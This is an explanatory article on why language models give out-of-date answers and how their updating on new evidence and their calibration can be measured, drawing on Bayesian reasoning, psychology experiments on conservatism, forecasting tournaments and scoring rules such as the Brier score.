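# Stale knowledge and failure to update on evidence in language models

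## What does it mean for a language model to fail to update?

A language model fails to update when it receives information newer than its training data and its answers change less than that information warrants. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It is trained on text from before a certain date and then used for months or years. Meanwhile governments change, firms merge and scientists revise their results, so part of what the model learned goes out of date. The model can still answer correctly if it is given newer information, such as a news article, a search result or today's date.

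### Weights and context

A language model draws on two sources when it answers, parametric knowledge and context. Parametric knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Context is the text the model receives when somebody uses it, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, attached documents, search results and earlier turns of the conversation. A model can name the capital of France from its weights. But if a user pastes in a private contract and asks when it expires, the answer has to come from the context, because the contract was never in the training data.

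Developers sometimes use context to supply facts missing from a model's parametric knowledge. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 came out later that month, but its training data ended before the suspension, so Anthropic described the episode in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced the passage, which says that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic also instructed the model to confirm the suspension and not deny it.

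A patch like this works only while the text stays in the context, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A model that reads several web pages to answer one question starts the next conversation without them, as Jozefiak points out in *How stale is your AI?*, an online tracker of model dates.

### Training and the knowledge cutoff

Developers now train large models in roughly three stages, as *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes. The first, pretraining, is among the most expensive. Over several months, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of general text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge during this stage. A middle stage uses "textbook quality" material to strengthen particular abilities. Post-training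 then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, reasons through problems and uses tools.

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates good example answers to a set of prompts. Another model, called the teacher, often writes those answers. The trained model can then pick up the teacher's habits as well as its facts, possibly including the year it treats as current.

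The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. A developer could keep training a released model on newer text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is, gives two reasons why major updates of this kind are rare. Retraining a very large model is often impractical, and new data can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. So newer knowledge mostly comes with new models.

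Even a new model may not have newer knowledge. According to Shankar, developers often build several releases on one pretraining run and change only the later training stages. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same cutoff, August 2025, for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

People always use a model after its training cutoff, because the developer has to finish training and testing it before release, and customers keep using it afterward. The table compares the cutoffs of five models with their release dates. The cutoffs come from the laboratories' documentation: Anthropic's *Models overview* for Claude Fable 5.2, its separate pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Jozefiak gives the release dates for the OpenAI and Google models. For Claude Fable 5.2,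 the table uses the date it arrived on Google's platform, as recorded in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Released | Gap, from the end of the cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | about 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months |
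| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | about 4 months |

The gap is smallest at release. Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, and by then its knowledge will be more than sixteen months old. For many other models, outsiders cannot work out the gap. Jozefiak checked 20 current models on 16 September 2026 and could trace a cutoff to the developer for only ten. That count is probably a little low because it leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates that model to 2 September, and its card gives a cutoff.

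A single cutoff date also makes the boundary of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. Google DeepMind warns that in some domains the knowledge of Gemini 3.8 Flash may stop at January 2025, more than a year before the official cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found similar unevenness when they asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical procedure to find when the average score dropped. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then dropped sharply, as expected. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped in two steps, averaging 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a first round of training ended in early 2023 and later additions were more selective. However, the scores reflect caution as well as ignorance,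 because the model declined to answer nearly half of the questions from the middle period.

In a related test, Shankar gave models an eight-option multiple-choice quiz about what happened on particular days. Anthropic's published cutoff for Claude Opus 5 is May 2026, but on the quiz it seemed to know no more than models with a January 2026 cutoff. Shankar calls all of these results estimates. Some loss of knowledge before the cutoff is normal, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training text contains little about the latest events.

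Users also can't reliably find a model's cutoff by asking it, and a model that gets its own cutoff wrong is poorly equipped to judge which of its facts may be out of date. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year earlier than both the date xAI states and the date Pęzik and colleagues measured. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was September 2021, but the measured drop came in September 2023, and OpenAI had declared an even later date.

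### Four cases that look alike

A model can give an out-of-date answer for several reasons, and only some of them are failures to update. Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2026, when Tom Bell is mayor of an imaginary town called Harwick. In March, Ana Ruiz beats Bell in an election and takes office. People ask the model questions in October.

One user asks how many votes Ruiz received. The figure was never in the training data, and the model answers that it does not know. This is ignorance rather than a failure to update, because the model has received no evidence to update on. Admitting the gap is the right response.

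Another user asks who the mayor of Harwick is, and the model answers "Tom Bell". It has repeated a stale fact, one that was true in the training data but has since changed, and nothing in the context contradicts it. A more careful answer would mention that the information may be old. Pęzik and colleagues found a real example in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, whose knowledge cutoff they put at October 2023. They asked it indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. European regulations had set the limit at that level in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that its information might be out of date.

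Someone else pastes in a newspaper report of Ruiz's swearing-in and asks who the mayor is. The model answers that Bell is probably still in office and that the report may be mistaken. It has adjusted its answer too little in response to contrary evidence, which is usually called underreaction.

In the remaining case, the model can repeat the new fact but does not reason from it. After reading the report, it correctly answers that Ruiz is the mayor. But when the user then asks for help with the opening of a new bridge, it drafts an invitation to Mayor Bell. This failure is easier to miss because a test that only asks for the mayor's name would not detect it.

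The distinction affects which remedy works. A search tool can correct the stale answer by supplying the vote count, but only if the model uses it. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date if the wording does not show it. Search alone does not help a model that already has the newspaper report in its context and discounts it.

### How far evidence should move a probability

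To call a response too small, one needs a standard for the right size. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, provides one. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

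Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to the claim that Harwick has a new mayor, and then reads a local forum post that mentions one. Suppose also that such a post is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 1/4 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1. The model should now assign the claim a probability of 50%.

Say that it answers 30%. It has moved in the right direction, and it has covered 10 of the 30 percentage points. Percentage points are a poor ruler for this purpose, though, because the same evidence covers different distances from different starting points. The forum post that should take a model from 20% to 50% should take another model from 90% only to about 97%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, solve this, because on that scale a given piece of evidence shifts every starting probability by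 the same amount. With natural logarithms, 20% is −1.39, 30% is −0.85 and 50% is 0. The model moved 0.54 when the evidence called for 1.39, which is about 39% of the warranted move:

share of warranted move = (log-odds of the answer − log-odds of the prior) ÷ log of the likelihood ratio

The model's answer would have been right if the post were 1.7 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, but the actual ratio was four. A share of 0% means that the answer did not change in response to the evidence, and a negative share means that it moved in the wrong direction. A share above 100% means that the model overreacted. In the same example, an answer of 80% would be 200% of the warranted move.

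The measure breaks down when a model answers exactly 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite, and it becomes unstable when the evidence is so weak that the warranted move is close to zero. A harder problem is that researchers need to know the likelihood ratio. They can fix it by design, for instance with a sensor that has a stated error rate, and psychologists have long tested people with artificial set-ups like this. Nobody knows the exact ratio for a real news story, but a researcher can ask the model how likely the story would be under each possibility and check whether its final answer fits. This only tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model can pass while being wrong about the world.

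### Believing the context too readily

A document in the context may be false, outdated, satirical or written to mislead the model, so Bayes' rule does not require the model to accept it. If a claim has a prior probability of 0.1% and an unreliable source makes it 20 times more likely, the posterior is still only about 2%. A model that still doubts the claim has updated correctly, though it may look stubborn to a casual reader.

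For this reason, a test of updating also has to measure the opposite failure, which is accepting false evidence. On 100 questions, each paired with a document that correctly reports a recent change, a model that copies whatever the document states will get a perfect score. The same model will get every question wrong if the documents are false. Training only on the first set would reward copying and produce a model that is easy to fool.

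Testing with evidence of varying strength gives a finer check. Some items should have a likelihood ratio well above 1, some a ratio of 1, which should leave the model's probability unchanged, and some a ratio below 1, which should lower it. A model that updates well changes its probability in proportion to the strength of the evidence. One that gives its context too much weight will also rise from 20% when the evidence carries no information.

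## How are updating failures measured in human forecasters?

By the 1960s, psychologists were measuring how people revise probabilities, and tests of language models borrow many of their designs. Laboratory experimenters can fix the strength of the evidence in advance, but researchers who study real forecasters cannot, so they measure accuracy or check whether a person's successive forecasts form a coherent sequence.

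### Two bags of chips

The classic design comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards and his collaborators. One bag contains 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter takes one of the bags and draws 12 chips at random, returning each to the bag before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Participants then estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

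A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. Each blue chip therefore cancels a red one, and the sample is equivalent to four red chips, with a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6. The bags were equally likely at the start, so the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 97% that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

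Most people answered around 70%, according to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university. An answer of 70% would have been right after a single red chip, and on the log-odds scale it is a quarter of the warranted move.

Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, described people's changes of opinion in response to evidence as orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but too small. He called this conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments in which conservatism stayed the same whatever the prior was and however many chips people saw. It shrank when each chip carried less information, as happens when the two bags the chips might have come from have more similar contents.

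People also differ a good deal. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* reports three later experiments that measured each participant separately. Many but not all participants were conservative. Most also gave too little weight to the prior, a different error called base-rate neglect, and averaging across participants can hide both errors.

### Worthless numbers and mixed evidence

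Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, tested whether people change their estimates in response to irrelevant information, whereas the bag experiments test whether people update enough on relevant evidence. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below it. Then they estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, according to Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*.

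The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the two groups should have given about the same answers. Their medians differed by 20 points when the wheel numbers differed by 55, so about 36% of the difference carried over to the answers. The design is easy to reuse because the experimenter only compares two groups randomly assigned to different numbers and doesn't need to know the true percentage.

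Anchoring differs from conservatism because the starting number in the wheel experiment is noise, whereas the starting point in the bag experiment is a legitimate prior. People who let the wheel's number move their estimates are overreacting to it. Anchoring is still often listed beside conservatism as a reason why people update too little, since in both cases people start from a number and adjust too timidly.

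In both designs, everybody agrees, or should agree, on what the evidence means. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) used a subject on which people disagree about the evidence, capital punishment. They showed 48 undergraduates, some in favour of the death penalty and some against, two purported studies of whether it deters crime. One seemed to support the student's existing belief and the other seemed to contradict it. Students on both sides rated the study that seemed to support their belief as more convincing, in both its procedures and its results, and reported corresponding shifts in belief.

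Under Bayes' rule, two people who start far apart can move further apart in log-odds only if they assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. So the students may have judged the evidence unfairly but then combined it correctly with their priors. Some of that judgment is defensible, because a surprising result is a reason to check a study's methods, but people are at fault when they accept equally weak methods behind a result they like.

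The claim that mixed evidence drives opponents further apart has held up less well than the finding that people rate such evidence in a biased way. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues. They also observed polarization in the attitude change that people reported on capital punishment. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later article in *Psychological Science*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate to an extreme position from those who began neutral and formed a view. The first pattern occurred, but infrequently. A test that records the probability before and after the evidence is safer than one that asks people how much they have changed their minds.

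### Weak and strong evidence

For decades, the bag-and-chip experiments supported the view that people update too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the experiments had mostly used strong evidence. A 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin covered some 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, and in every treatment where participants saw a single draw, the draw pointed to the correct answer at least 60% of the time.

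Augenblick and colleagues replaced the bags with two decks of cards, one green and one purple, and recruited 500 people online. In one version, the green deck contained 52% spades and the purple deck 52% diamonds. In the most lopsided version, the split was 95 to 5. A computer chose a deck at random and showed the suit of one card. Because both decks were equally likely, the probability that the card came from the deck with more cards of that suit was equal to the suit's share of that deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact mental arithmetic difficult.

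Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. When the correct answer was 67% or more, people moved too little, as in the older studies. Between 60% and 67% Augenblick and colleagues found no clear error either way, and below 60% people moved too far. They treated the very weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The researchers summarised the pattern with a curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

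Strength here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table converts the curve back into probabilities.

| Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | Share of warranted move |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 53% | 161% |
| 60% | about 61% | 109% |
| 64% | about 64% | 100% |
| 80% | about 76% | 81% |
| 95% | about 88% | 68% |

Overreaction to weak evidence is small in percentage points, which may be one reason it went unnoticed. It matters more when weak evidence arrives every day and each piece moves the forecast a little too far.

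The curve doesn't fully explain the older experiments. When applied to Edwards's sample as a whole, it gives an answer of about 90%, well above the typical 70%. Part of the remaining gap may come from a separate error, responding too little to the quantity of evidence, which people made when Augenblick and colleagues varied the number of cards.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the main pattern by suggesting that people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of its strength. People therefore treat it as moderately strong, which makes them overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Participants with more practice at the task showed less of the effect, as the explanation predicts. To check that the effect was not an artefact of card decks, the researchers asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win after each of a series of events. The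 fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

Even this pattern does not always hold. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation, and that someone who neglects more than one of them may overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The form of the question also matters. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, compared people who drew inferences with people who revised forecasts from the same information, and found underreaction in the inferences. Augenblick and colleagues cite that work as evidence that other kinds of judgment can produce overreaction. Findings from experiments with card decks therefore may not apply to news stories.

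### Is conservatism just distrust?

An answer of 70% in the bag experiment is wrong only if the participant should believe the experimenter. A participant might suspect that the bags were not filled as described, or that somebody selected the chips instead of drawing them at random. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in belief revision and participant skepticism*, considered whether such scepticism might account for conservatism. The objection is serious because psychologists do sometimes present invented material as real.

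If the objection is right, a participant who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can still look conservative. Suppose a participant thinks that half of all draws are genuine and that the other half are equally likely to be red or blue whichever bag is in use. The chance of a red chip is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 from the mostly red bag and 0.4 from the other. The likelihood ratio of a red chip falls from 2.33 to 1.5, and Edwards's sample supports a probability of about 84% instead of 97%.

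To bring the answer down to 70%, however, the participant would have to regard about three quarters of the draws as worthless. That is a lot of distrust, though a smaller amount could explain part of the shortfall. Distrust also fits Phillips and Edwards' finding that weaker evidence produces less conservatism. A participant who trusts half the draws makes 49% of the warranted move for a 60/40 bag and only 33% for a 95/5 bag.

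But distrust of this kind can only make evidence look weaker, so it cannot explain the overreaction in the card experiments, where participants treated a 52% card as twice as strong as it is. An experimenter can also reduce the ambiguity by asking participants how reliable they think the source is and calculating the correct posterior from each participant's answer.

### Revision in forecasting tournaments

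From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, sponsored a tournament in forecasting world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, who could revise their probabilities at any time until a question closed. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined 515 volunteers who had worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The analysis covered 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months.

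The researchers measured how often each person revised a forecast, how large the revisions were, and how often the person entered the same number again, which they called a confirmation. For example, someone who gives 25%, re-enters 25%, rises to 45% and then drops to 9% has made one confirmation and two revisions, which average 28 percentage points. The volunteers made an average of two forecasts per question, including the first, and their revisions averaged 20 percentage points.

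Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated the split 50 times. This kept luck on particular questions from creating a false link between habits and accuracy. They scored accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43, and the two mixed groups averaged 0.37 and 0.39. People who often confirmed their old forecasts did slightly worse than others with similar habits. The best performers, whom the project called superforecasters and put into teams, updated even more often and by smaller amounts, with about five forecasts per question and revisions of 11 points.

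The forecasters who made small revisions were the most accurate, but the typical forecaster still underreacted slightly. Atanasov and colleagues found this by recalculating each person's last forecast as if every revision had been smaller or larger. Smaller revisions reduced accuracy by up to 4%. Making revisions 20 to 30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%, but 65% of people would have gained from larger revisions.

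Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate on their first forecast and had less to correct. Those who updated frequently started no better than anyone else but finished well ahead, so frequent revision was associated with learning from the news. Frequent updaters also knew more about politics and clicked on more news links, whereas those who made small revisions scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning.

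These are mostly correlations, but the project also ran an experiment in which it randomly assigned about half its volunteers to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. Trained forecasters were more accurate and made revisions about 12% smaller, though they hadn't been told to make small ones. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's benefit. They caution that many of the tournament's questions depended on subtle cues, and that small revisions may be a poorer sign of skill in fields where a single event can completely change the outlook, such as clinical trials.

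### A test that needs no answer key

Accuracy takes a long time to measure because the events have to happen first. It also cannot show whether a particular revision was the right size. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a test that works without knowing the correct probability or what the forecaster read.

The measurement relies on the martingale property, which says that a rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might give next, weighted by how likely each one is. If forecasters expected to give a probability of 60% tomorrow, they would already have a reason to give 60% today.

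A rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, and can keep moving that way for a long time. Suppose a mayor has a 10% chance of resigning in each of the next four weeks. The probability of a resignation within that time is 34.4%. After the first week, there is a 90% chance that the mayor is still in office and the forecast falls to 27.1%, and a 10% chance that the mayor has resigned and it jumps to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is 0.9 × 27.1% + 0.1 × 100%, which equals the original 34.4%.

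The second step links the size of revisions to the uncertainty they remove. Call today's probability p and tomorrow's q. Augenblick and Rabin define movement as (q − p)² and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Write E for an average over everything that might happen. The martingale property is E[q] = p, and it gives:

expected movement = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

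expected fall in uncertainty = (p − p²) − (E[q] − E[q²]) = E[q²] − p²

For a rational forecaster, the expected movement at each step equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The same holds for the totals over a series of forecasts, so if the question is eventually settled, expected total movement equals the uncertainty at the start. Forecasters are moving too much if they keep changing their minds without becoming more certain, and too little if they end up certain after hardly moving.

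Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, where the forecaster gives the probability that both will land heads. This probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The table adds a sluggish forecaster who reacts too little to the first toss.

| Tosses | Rational forecasts | Movement | Sluggish forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 25%, 35%, 100% | 0.4325 |
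| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 25%, 35%, 0% | 0.1325 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 15%, 0% | 0.0325 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 15%, 0% | 0.0325 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | | 0.1575 |

In the second row, the rational forecaster goes from 25% to 50% to 0%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125, far above the initial uncertainty of 0.1875, even though each update was correct. In the first row, the sluggish forecaster moves even more because the final correction is large. We therefore can't tell who is rational from either row alone, but we can from the averages. The rational forecaster's average movement equals the initial uncertainty, while the sluggish forecaster's is 16% too low.

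A single series of forecasts is evidence of faulty updating only if its total movement is extremely high. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, which is more than ten swings of 50 points each. No single series can show too little movement, because a rational forecast may approach certainty in tiny steps when no contrary news arrives. Across many series, chance variation averages out, and a standard statistical test can be used to check whether average movement differs from the average fall in uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin advise using that test only when total movement across the data set is at least 3.

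The test cannot detect an error in a step that starts from 50%, such as the first step in Edwards's experiment. For a step from p to q, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q), which is zero when p is 50%. An error in that step can still show up in later steps, especially when the series ends with the true outcome. The test also counts random noise in the stated probabilities as extra movement.

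A more important limitation for the study of stale knowledge is that forecasters who never see the news can pass the test. Suppose a forecaster answers 25% to many questions and never revises, and a quarter of the events happen. The average movement when the outcomes arrive is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, exactly as the rule requires. The test shows whether people react by the right amount to the information they take in. How often they revise is a better guide to whether they take any in.

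Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters from the early years of the same tournament and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error in the reported numbers would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement in their own sample, concentrated among people who made large revisions, although their simulation had suggested slight underreaction.

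Both results can be true because they measure different things. The simulation scored only each person's last forecast, while the movement test adds up every change in the forecast. A forecaster who overreacts to minor news and then stops short of the right answer will move too much by the movement test and too little by the simulation. The work on weak and strong signals predicts this combination, and Augenblick and colleagues found a similar one when they applied the movement test to prices in betting and financial markets. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much while the outcome was months away. In the last two weeks, when each day's news was more informative, they moved by about the right amount or too little.

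## How are a language model's probabilities scored, and how well calibrated are they?

Researchers who test a language model first have to decide what counts as its probability, because there are several ways to get one and the results can differ widely.

### Three ways to get a probability

One way to get a probability is to read it from the model's calculations. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or word fragment. A researcher can ask the model whether Harwick has a new mayor and compare the probability of "Yes" with that of "No". But token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not how likely a claim is to be true. If an answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is split among them. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the likelihood of the same claim under a factual and a non-factual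 condition, so that errors common to both cancel out. If the model reasons before it answers, the final "Yes" may have a probability near 100% only because the reasoning has already reached that conclusion. Companies also often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models.

A simpler method, which works with any model, is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer each question and give a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right. They caution that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the way the model follows instructions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, gave nearly all its answers a probability either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing authors'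 ages. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so the number mostly reflected which model had answered.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the model gives each answer. This measures consistency. A model whose training data names Tom Bell as mayor may answer "Tom Bell" 20 times out of 20 and still be out of date. Counting works especially badly for forecasts. A model that assigns an event a 70% probability may answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is the more likely answer, so the count would give a probability of 100%.

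Forecasting systems avoid that problem by asking for a probability on each run and averaging the results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and usually makes five separate runs per question. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The runs' probabilities varied widely. One run, which identified the site's maps as static, gave 28%, but the average was 57%, and the event did not happen. The spread suggests that the forecast depended heavily on which pages each search found.

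A model's stated confidence may also be a poor predictor of how often it succeeds. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between a model's stated confidence on a question and its success rate over repeated attempts. On questions where the model stated at least 70% confidence, it succeeded in about 24% of attempts.

### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

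Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the worst possible score is 1. The tournament study by Atanasov and colleagues used a scale twice as large, so their best group's 0.29 corresponds to 0.145 here.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. If an event happens after a forecast of 80%, the score is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it doesn't happen, the score is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

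Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. To see this for the Brier score, suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². The score the forecaster should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

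The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

The expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is (p − q) ÷ (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute difference between p and the outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% should expect a difference of 0.42 after saying 70% but only 0.30 after saying 100%, so this score rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have.

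The two proper scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9, and after a forecast of 0% it is infinite. A model that is completely certain of a stale fact can therefore make its average logarithmic score infinite with one answer. Murphy's system limits the probabilities it submits to between 2% and 98%, which limits the penalty for a mistake under either rule.

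Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration directly. Researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share of those events that happened. ECE is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns a 62% probability to each of 100 events, of which 68 happen, and a 68% probability to each of another 100, of which 62 happen. In a single 60–70% bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With bins of 60–65% and 65–70%, the ECE is 0.06. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure partly for this reason. ECE is also not a proper score, because a forecaster can get a perfect result by giving the overall frequency for every event, whatever they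 believe about each one.

### Why calibration is not enough

A decomposition published in 1973 shows what calibration leaves out. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, researchers group forecasts with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events occurred. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and it is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, so it depends only on the events.

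Suppose several models forecast whether each of 1,000 towns has a new mayor, and 300 of the towns do. Local newspapers have reported signs of a change in 500 towns, and 250 of these have a new mayor. Of the other 500 towns, only 50 do. A model that ignores the newspapers and gives every town a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the towns have a new mayor. Its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

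A model that uses the reports correctly gives a probability of 50% for the first group and 10% for the second, and is also perfectly calibrated. Each group's frequency differs from the overall 0.3 by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and the Brier score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. The table also includes one model that underreacts to the reports and one that overreacts.

| Model | Forecasts for the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score | ECE |
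|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reports | 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Uses them correctly | 50% and 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Underreacts | 40% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Overreacts | 60% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | infinite | 0.10 |

The model that doesn't use the newspapers ties for the best ECE, ahead of the one that uses them but adjusts its probabilities too little, so calibration alone cannot reveal a failure to use evidence. The Brier score penalises this failure, but only comparing it with the best achievable score shows how much information the model has missed.

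The two failures also need different treatment. The underreacting model still gives the two groups of towns different forecasts, so a researcher who knew how much it underreacts could correct those forecasts from 40% and 20% to 50% and 10%. This kind of adjustment can't help the first model, because its forecasts contain no information about which towns changed mayor. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, similarly notes that overconfident forecasters may separate likely events from unlikely ones well but still lose accuracy because their probabilities are too extreme.

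### Calibration on factual questions

On factual questions, a model usually forecasts whether its own answer is right. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, researchers found in 2022 that language models could express well-calibrated confidence when prompted suitably. Later work found that post-training could damage this ability, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

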